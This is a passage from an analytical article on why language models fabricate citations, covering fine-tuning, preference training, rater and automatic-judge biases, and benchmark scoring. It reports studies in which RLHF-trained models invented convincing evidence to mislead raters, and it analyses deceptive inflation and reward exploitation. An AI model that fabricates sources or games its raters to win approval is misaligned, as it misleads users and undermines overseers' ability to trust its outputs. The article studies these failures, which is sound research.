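Fabrication rose with the number of citations. For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation was 4.8% for the base models and 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the increase had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Across all the questions, that stage multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 10. After preference training, the odds were 17 times those of the base model, and the last stage left them unchanged. Reward models that penalize hedging may have contributed to the later rise, but they can't explain the first and largest rise, during supervised fine-tuning.

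The base models seldom cited anything, often because they failed to follow the instruction, and Naboulsi counted an answer without citations as free of fabrication. Their low fabrication rate therefore does not mean that they were more careful.

The results of Chen and colleagues support this reading. They compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and required both to fill in a fixed list of references. When asked for five, the base model got 5.0% of its references entirely right and the fine-tuned model 6.8%, and the two were almost equally good at titles. Fine-tuning had hardly changed the accuracy of the references the model was required to give. The biggest change in Naboulsi's experiment may therefore have been in how readily the models gave references at all.

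Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, fabrication didn't rise most steeply for obscure works, and a second analysis with three more models gave the same result. This counts against a simple version of the argument about example answers. If fine-tuning mainly taught models to assert what they hadn't learned, we would expect the largest increase for papers they were unlikely to have memorized. A general habit of adding citations fits the data better, though example answers could also teach that habit.

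When Naboulsi asked the fine-tuned models for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. The 73.7% figure includes a correction Naboulsi made after finding that the original method had accepted too many false citations as real. Without the correction, it is 57.2%.

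The same request for citations lowered the rate in the three base models. But in a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, it raised the rate from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it had in the fine-tuned models. Naboulsi has no explanation for this. If Qwen2.5-72B really had no fine-tuning, the habit of inventing sources when asked for them may not always begin there.

Another prompt asked for citations but added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across all versions of the three original models, 31.9% of answers then contained a citation, compared with 66.6% when the prompt asked for citations without adding this. Models can therefore leave out many references when a user invites them to, but the lower total doesn't show that they left out mainly the invented ones, as they would have to do for this to work well.

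## How preference feedback rewards complete and confident answers

Preference training made the models in Naboulsi's experiment cite even more often than they had after supervised fine-tuning. If raters overlook a false reference when comparing answers, none of the later steps that turn their comparisons into a training signal corrects the mistake.

### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is an early and well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how 40 contractors were hired to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then rank alternative model answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last step used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and only the reward model scored the answers.

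A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers commonly link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which depends on which answer the rater chose but not on the rater's reasons.

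The language model then writes answers to new prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. With no other constraint, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize the average of:

r(answer) − λ × ln(p(answer) ÷ p₀(answer))

The current model gives the answer probability p, the starting model gave it probability p₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/λ).

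Direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and others, removes the separate reward model. It uses the last result in reverse, and treats the change in an answer's probability as its score:

r(answer) = λ × ln(p(answer) ÷ p₀(answer))

Strictly, the score also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The developer puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. This method is simpler, but it uses the same choices, including any that raters made without checking a source.

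### When raters miss a false reference

Suppose a user asks for the source of a finding, and the model has no real one to give. One possible answer is complete and includes a fabricated citation. The other gives the same explanation but admits that it can't name a source. Suppose also that raters prefer the complete answer 80% of the time when they miss the fabrication, and 10% of the time when they catch it. If they catch a share c of the fabrications, the complete answer wins this share of comparisons:

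0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × c = 0.8 − 0.7c

It wins more than half of them when c is below 3/7, or about 43%. The reward gap is the score lead that produces the same share of wins in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Fabrications caught (%) | Comparisons won by the complete answer (%) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 66 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 52 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 38 | −0.49 |
| 100 | 10 | −2.20 |

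Training can turn raters' modest preference for one kind of answer into a model that gives it almost every time. Suppose raters catch 20% of the fabrications and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With a λ of 1, the best model under the objective gives the complete answer 66% of the time, just as often as raters chose it. With a λ of 0.1, the odds in favour of the complete answer rise to about 760 to 1, so the model would almost never give the honest answer, even though raters chose it in a third of the comparisons. Real training usually stops short of this ideal solution, so the effect would be smaller.

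Careful raters may not be enough either. In the example, every complete answer contains a fabricated citation, but in practice many would cite real works, and raters would rightly prefer those. Suppose that 40% of complete answers contain a fabrication and raters catch every one. Complete answers then win 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish real references from false ones will learn that average and still score complete answers higher. Naser's small program could partly distinguish them by their text, so a reward model might learn to do the same, but it would miss many false ones.

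### Confidence, hedging and refusals

The percentages in this example are invented, but there is some evidence on how often raters miss factual errors and what they penalize instead. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

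In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in different styles, including a cautious one and an assertive one. They checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
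| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers' ranking of the styles by errors was the reverse of the researchers'. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, perhaps because these were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers found the most there. The crowdworkers' figure is about a fifth of the researchers' for ordinary answers, close to the 20% catch rate in the example above, and less than a tenth for assertive answers. These ratios only roughly estimate the catch rate, since crowdworkers may also have marked some correct answers as wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and concede that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased.

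Crowdworkers had to look for seven kinds of error in each pair of answers, and the instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The raters whose comparisons trained one open reward model had a mild bias against hedging but no preference for added certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four collections of these comparisons. Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than expressions of either doubt or certainty. Hosking and colleagues' results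 fit this reasonably well, since the assertive style raised quality scores only slightly and the cautious style had the lowest scores.

The reward model trained on these collections penalized doubt heavily. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an answer. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, confident openings 0.82, and doubtful openings −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings would mean raters preferred the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did in the data. The doubtful openings stopped at phrases such as "I think it's", before naming a city, so the scores may not apply to full answers.

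A reference is a plain statement, and readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In another experiment by the same team, 25 people read the openings of answers to difficult questions about capitals and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A false reference can therefore look reliable simply because it is given without a hedge.

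*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models respond when an answer states its confidence as a number. The researchers took two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer had won or lost its original comparison. A model trained with direct preference optimization showed the same bias when used to rate answers. When the researchers gave the better answer in a pair a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models favoured the worse answer much more often than before.

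This is consistent with the finding that raters don't prefer added certainty. A confidence of 2 out of 10 is a strong hedge, so the test can't separate a reward for high confidence from a penalty on low confidence. Either would push a language model toward expressing higher confidence. Before preference training, the models that Leng and colleagues tested gave a wide range of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions. Afterwards, their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

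Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that had won their comparisons and low confidence on those that had lost. On a set of mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the new reward had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower than one trained in the usual way, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. But this method treats the winning answer as the good one. If raters chose an answer because they missed its fabricated citation, the new reward model learns to favour high confidence in that answer too.

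All the reward models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Raters who cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on flawed ratings. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Human raters judged both models' output before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

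The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one based on ratings of similar answers and the other on general comparisons between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because their raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong output accepted before (%) | Wrong output accepted after (%) |
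|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Raters approved more of the models' output after training, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

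The question-answering model invented evidence before training, and that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. It still invented evidence after training, but more convincingly. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with a long quotation that credited economic figures to named researchers and gave the years of their studies. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. The rater had the passage, but only three minutes to search its 5,000 tokens.

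Training against a reward for true correctness made the models more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. This points to the flawed reward as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Giving raters unlimited time may not fix the reward, because the task ratings came from people who had no time limit, though the researchers did not compare time limits directly. The experiment is limited as evidence about citations, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and the tasks did not ask for references.

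*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what matters. In its model, raters form a belief about what they can't see and choose the answer with the higher expected value under that belief. A standard reward model then learns how valuable an answer appears to raters, which may differ from its true value.

To apply this to citations, suppose a real reference is worth 1, a fabricated one −2 and no reference 0. A rater who only reads a reference, and believes with probability q that it is real, expects its value to be:

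q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2

If the rater is 90% sure that such references are real, they will value both real and fabricated ones at 0.7. A model with no real reference to give then scores 0 for giving none and 0.7 for inventing one, although the invented one is actually worth −2. Inventing a reference scores higher than giving none whenever the rater is more than two-thirds sure that such references are real.

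Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the same situation always looks the same to raters. Suppose raters would reward some other behaviour more than the truly best one. Compared with the best behaviour, the one they reward most must then have at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the behaviour more and it looks better to them. The second is overjustification, in which raters underestimate the behaviour less but its true value is lower. Inventing a reference is an example of deceptive inflation. A model that spent a paragraph defending every sound reference, at the expense of the answer, would be overjustifying. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive, and Lang and colleagues show that both can also arise with direct preference optimization.

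Collecting more ratings does not help if raters can't tell real references from fabricated ones, because their choices still reflect only the average value they expect a reference to have. Making raters more suspicious doesn't help much either. If they learn that half of a model's references are false, q falls to 0.5 and every reference appears to be worth −0.5, so training would discourage real references along with fabricated ones.

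The theorem assumes that the system being trained has all the information the raters lack. A language model without search can't look up whether a work exists. At most, it has the imperfect internal signals that researchers have found with probes. Some of its false references may therefore be plain mistakes that the reward didn't discourage.

### Indifference to truth as a philosophical claim

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes a broader argument based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. DeVilling argues that preference training rewards answers for pleasing the user rather than for being true, so confident fabrication follows from the reward itself. One of his examples is invented references in perfect format. He proposes rewarding models for matching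 the firmness of their claims to the evidence.

DeVilling's argument is conceptual and presents no new data, so its claims about raters depend on its sources, which support them only weakly. He states that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged and accurate one. He cites a 2020 paper by Stiennon and others on training models to summarize text, but people who rate a summary can compare it with the original, so the task is a poor guide to how they rate claims they can't check. He also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over physicians' answers. As he acknowledges, that study did not independently assess accuracy, so it can't show that evaluators preferred wrong answers.

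One of his citations also leads to the wrong paper. He refers to Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, but his reference list gives a different paper by the same first author from the same year. Both papers are real, and people make this kind of mistake without using a language model.

Zhou and colleagues' data are better evidence about raters, but they support only the weaker claim that people mildly dislike hedging. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lower an answer's score, which conflicts with the idea that truth earns no reward. Naboulsi's results suggest that preference training is not the only cause of fabricated references.

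### Errors that raters can see

Preference training seems to reduce some kinds of hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. These comparisons include the effects of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from preference training. InstructGPT also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, so preference training doesn't always remove hedging.

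Kalai and Vempala call errors about a text in the prompt closed-domain hallucinations, and errors about the wider world open-domain ones. They note that OpenAI reported a greater reduction in the closed-domain kind in 2023. This would be expected if preference training works best on errors that raters can check, since raters have the source in a closed-domain task but only the reference itself when a model writes one from memory.

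Raters with more time and better tools could catch more of these errors. Hosking and colleagues suggest training raters and paying them to be accurate, or combining the judgements of several people. Developers can also build comparisons from fact checks instead of general impressions. But looking up just one reference for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would have taken 16 people more than a year at the pace of the *GhostCite* team's manual check.

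## How the mere presence of citations sways raters and automatic judges

Raters can see that an answer cites a source even if they don't look it up. In human writing, a citation is some evidence of quality, because the writer usually had to find the source and perhaps read it. Inventing a source is also risky, since anyone who looks for it can expose the writer.

Suppose half the writers on a subject are careful. Careful writers give a source for a claim 80% of the time, and careless ones only 20%, because finding sources takes work. A reader who sees a source should then raise their estimate of the chance that the writer was careful from 50% to 80%. If careless writers could produce references without any work and also did so 80% of the time, the estimate should stay at 50%. A language model can write a reference as easily as any other line of text, but a reader used to human writing may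 still react as if the chance were 80%.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, suggest that people treat a citation as social proof, a sign that somebody else endorses the answer. They also suggest that being able to check a source reassures people even if they never do.

### Experiments on trust

Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed its web address. Some participants got links from a web search on the answer, and others got random links from other people's questions.

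Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In the main analysis, citations added 0.39 points, but random ones lost 0.27 of that, which left them about 0.13 points above no citations. The paper doesn't report whether this difference is statistically significant. Its only direct comparison covers random citations that participants checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the average without citations.

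The lower trust in random citations is puzzling. Participants could recognize a random link only by moving the mouse over it, and they checked citations in just 193 of 1,976 answers. To lower the overall average by 0.27, the checked answers would have had to lose about 2.7 points each, far more than they did. Participants' trust in later answers also didn't fall significantly after they checked a citation. The lower trust may therefore be due to chance differences between the groups. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes any difference between groups, including the main effect of citations, look more certain than it is.

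People who checked citations also gave lower ratings. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check it.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence on false citations, from a preregistered randomized experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations significantly raised trust in AI search results, even when they were incorrect or hallucinated. People who trusted AI search more also spent less time evaluating its results. A false citation might therefore discourage readers from doing the checking that would expose it.

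### Votes for answers with more citations

Developers train models on choices between answers, which may not follow the same pattern as trust ratings. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such choices from a public website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

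The study added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula and found that answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit lead in citations on the study's normalized scale gets about 55% of the votes. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334. Longer answers have room for more citations, so some of the apparent effect of citations may be due to length.

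For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was cited for. Users rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) about as much as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

The models cited pages they had found, so this is evidence about unsupported citations rather than fabricated ones. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered related subjects or came close to supporting the claim, so users may still have found them useful. The study is also correlational, and Miroyan and colleagues point out that answers with more citations may be more factual or more comprehensive.

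Citations had the largest effect when users asked for analysis and no significant effect when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging. Perhaps users rely less on citations when they can try the advice themselves.

### Usefulness and accuracy in four search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that the systems people rated as more useful had less accurate citations. The researchers sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. Human raters first scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an answer was helpful and informative. Only then did they open the cited pages and judge whether these supported the answer.

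| System | Usefulness (1–5) | Citations that support their sentence (%) | Sentences fully supported by citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 |

The correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but it was calculated from only four averages, one per system. It doesn't show that individual answers with worse citations seemed more useful, and the systems differed in many other ways.

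Liu and colleagues think copying was the cause. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes made its answers irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

The study shows that ratings of usefulness can be high even when most sentences lack support. Training a model only on such ratings would do little to reward accurate citation. The study doesn't show that people reward the presence of citations, because raters found YouChat the most useful even though it often gave no citation at all.

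### Experts who can open the sources

People with more expertise and access to the sources seem to respond differently to citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two datasets in which raters chose between answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by people with doctoral-level training. Raters in both could consult the cited sources.

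Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with this formula:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, and one that cites a single source four times scores 0.

In SciArena, an answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its lead in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, and fell by 3.5 points when its lead in number of citations grew by the same measure. In ResearchQA, the chance rose by 11.7 points and fell by 6.5 points, respectively. Citing a new source increases both diversity and number, so these raters may have disliked repeated citations of the same source rather than long lists of sources.

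The ResearchQA raters also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Experts can therefore notice some faults in citations, but a fabricated reference produces no mismatch if the citation in the text matches an entry in the list.

### Automatic judges and apparent authority

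Developers often replace human raters with automatic judges, which are cheaper and faster. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and others tested whether fake references affect both. Fake references and rich formatting swayed automatic judges as well as human ones, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that the 2024 study also found judges prone to overlooking misinformation.

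*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted this method to test for authority bias, the tendency to give an answer more credit because it appears to have authoritative support. The test used book citations, website references and quotations from famous people.

A judge's explanation may not reveal this bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as expert to those labelled as human, and preferred both to answers labelled as written by a language model or of unknown origin. In one test, GPT-4o showed a strong preference of this kind but never mentioned the label in its explanations.

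A judge that can check the facts can still be swayed by a false claim. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of data. But the judge had also seen a false assessment attributed to an expert, and it gave the agent a failing score of 0.70. Without the false assessment, the score was 0.99. This is a single example and doesn't involve citations, but a judge that opens a cited source could make the same mistake.

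### Whether judges notice damaged references

Automatic judges can favour diverse citations without favouring a larger number of them. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the comparisons from SciArena and ResearchQA without being able to open the sources. The models were Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork, the last of which was trained specifically as a judge. In SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the human raters did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. But Skywork strongly preferred fewer citations (−12.8 points), Llama slightly preferred fewer, and the other two had no significant preference.

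Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list, and nothing else, in one answer of each ResearchQA pair. In separate tests, they gave the references future years, gave them wrong past years, shuffled the words in the titles, or swapped web addresses between references. The first three changes made every judge less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses had a smaller effect, 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was significant for only two judges.

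The results partly fit the idea that judges respond to form more than truth, because a shuffled title looks wrong to any reader but a swapped address usually doesn't. The results for years are harder to explain this way. Wrong past years hurt an answer more than future years did, even though a future year is the more obvious error. The judges may have recognized some of the papers. They may also have preferred recent work, since *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that judges favour answers with a 2025 label over those with a 1950 label.

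None of these changes replaced a real reference with a well-formed fabricated one, which would be the most relevant test. The four judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger judges may recognize more papers.

### Graders of long research reports

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with many citations, are harder to judge. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) examined the errors automatic graders make on these reports. The most common error, at 63.5%, was judging a report on features unrelated to the main grading criteria. Another 7.7% of errors came from mistaking length, organization or formatting for quality. The graders often favored reports with dense tables and figures without considering whether the data was correct or traceable to a source.

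In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, along with the citations and excerpts from the sources. They agreed with an automatic grader 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported a claim, and 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, or about 26% of all judgements on that question, the grader accepted a claim that the researcher did not. The grader's errors therefore mostly favoured the system that wrote the report.

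*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Five people reviewed a grader's scores on 254 criteria and found 97.5% of its scores and explanations reasonable. But they saw the grader's reasoning before deciding, and it may have persuaded them. The criteria came from only ten reports, and the study doesn't give a separate result for citations, so the grader could still be too lenient about sources.

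### When more citations do mean a better answer

Raters can have good reason to prefer an answer with citations. In *Search Arena*, a version of Perplexity's model that retrieved more web content also cited more sources, and it won 63.9% of its comparisons, against 57.6% for the version that retrieved less. Users who voted for the answer with more citations may often have been choosing the one with more research behind it. A citation that supports its claim is also useful because it lets the reader check the claim.

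This defence is weaker for models that write references from memory, because a longer list doesn't mean that the model found or read more. Even when models could search, users in *Search Arena* favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Unless irrelevant citations also tend to accompany better answers, users were giving answers some credit just for having citations.

A preference for citations can also be reasonable for a reader but harmful as a training signal. If research produces both better answers and more citations, a reader can use the citations to guess which answer is better. But a developer who rewards citations can train the model to add them without doing the research, and as it does this more often, citations become a weaker sign of quality.

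### From a judge's preference to a trained habit

Training can use an automatic judge's score as the reward instead of a reward model's score. In the best possible model, the odds of one answer over another are then the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(d/λ), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

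Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a citation, real or fabricated, and λ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of citing by e⁵, or about 148. A model that originally cited a source in 20% of its answers would do so in about 97%. If 40% of the answers with citations contain a fabrication, both before and after training, the share of all answers with a fabrication rises from 8% to 39%. The judge causes this increase even though it rewards real and fabricated citations equally. In practice, the 40% could also rise, because the model would start citing sources for questions where it has no real source to cite.

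The direction of a judge's errors therefore matters as well as their number. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges on 1,248 decisions about whether sources were relevant and supported claims. They warn that a common measure of accuracy, the F1 score, hides the bias that reinforcement learning would strengthen. The formula is:

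F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of sound citations the judge accepts, FP the number of bad ones it accepts, and FN the number of sound ones it rejects.

Suppose two judges each check 60 sound citations and 40 bad ones. The lenient judge accepts all the sound ones and 12 of the bad ones. The strict judge accepts 50 of the sound ones and none of the bad ones. Both have an F1 of 0.91, but the lenient judge would reward a model for 30% of its bad citations, while the strict judge would reward none of them and discourage some sound ones.

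These calculations show only how a judge's bias could increase fabrication. Experiments have shown that citations can raise people's trust and that references can sway some automatic judges, but the claim that training on such judgements leads real models to fabricate more references is an inference.

Naboulsi comes closest to testing this inference. He trained a small preference model only on visible features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of fine-tuned models 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations constant showed that it preferred quantity. In his experiment, a judge that counted citations without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricated more.

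But that doesn't show such a preference made the models fabricate citations. Naboulsi did not vary the reward, and most of the rise in fabrication came before preference training. He also notes that the models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite sources. His answer to whether fabricated citations result from models exploiting their reward is "possibly, but not proven".

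Other experiments have varied the training but did not examine citations. Wen and colleagues studied flawed ratings. Naboulsi also cites a 2026 study in which Qi and others trained a model on 80 tasks with rewards it could exploit. The model then misbehaved in situations very different from those tasks.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only how the reward treats citations. One copy could receive credit for any citation, another only for real ones, and a third for none. Researchers would then measure how often each copy cites and what share of its citations are fabricated, since a rise in either could produce more false references. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published, though research on training with automatic judges is growing quickly and one may have been missed.

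## How benchmark scoring makes guessing pay

Most benchmarks use binary scoring, giving one point for an answer that matches the key and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. Guessing 10 September gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance gives it none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

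### Why abstaining is never the best response

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under binary grading, the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, for any question and any state of knowledge. A grader is binary if it scores every answer either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows the question, the plausible answers and the scoring rule, but not which answers are right.

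The proof starts from the fact that at least one plausible answer scores 1. That answer can't be an abstention, because abstaining always scores zero. The test-taker's probabilities that each answer is right must therefore add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many plausible answers, at least one has a probability above zero. Giving that answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

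The proof assumes that the question has a right answer. If a user asks for the source of a claim that no paper supports, a guess and an abstention both score zero, so guessing neither raises nor lowers the score.

An error penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a model has to name the source of a finding, and its best candidate has a 30% chance of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns 0. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is:

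p − L × (1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and that a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. Binary scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing earns 0.3 points on average. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and with a penalty of 3 it earns 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. The model therefore scores higher on average by guessing under binary scoring and by abstaining under either penalty.

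Answering beats abstaining whenever the expected score is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). If a developer wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, solving t = L ÷ (1 + L) for L gives the penalty:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Threshold (%) | Penalty | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
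| 50 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.

A grader can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores in the version with a penalty, so the best response is the same. Kalai and colleagues find credit for abstaining easier to explain than a penalty. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense to answer only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

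Binary scoring also discourages a model from leaving out doubtful details. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a paper's title and authors right, and if it does, a 20% chance of also getting the DOI right. If the grader accepts only complete references, guessing the DOI earns 0.18 points on average and leaving it blank earns nothing. If the grader instead scored the DOI separately, adding 1 point for a correct one and subtracting 1 for a wrong one, guessing would lose 0.64 points on average, so leaving it blank would score higher.

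Guessing can also raise the score for a list of references. Suppose a user asks for five references, and the model is certain of three but has only a 30% chance of being right on each of the other two. If the grader gives one point for each real reference, listing all five earns 3.6 points on average, while listing only the three earns 3. If the grader also subtracts 3 points for each false reference, listing all five earns −0.6 points on average, while listing only the three still earns 3.

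### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common binary scoring is. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models only on their own benchmark. Together the four leaderboards cover ten benchmarks, with tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software.

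Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for instance, a response that admits uncertainty scores the same as a faulty repair. IFEval, another of the nine, tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words, and it combines several right-or-wrong checks into one score.
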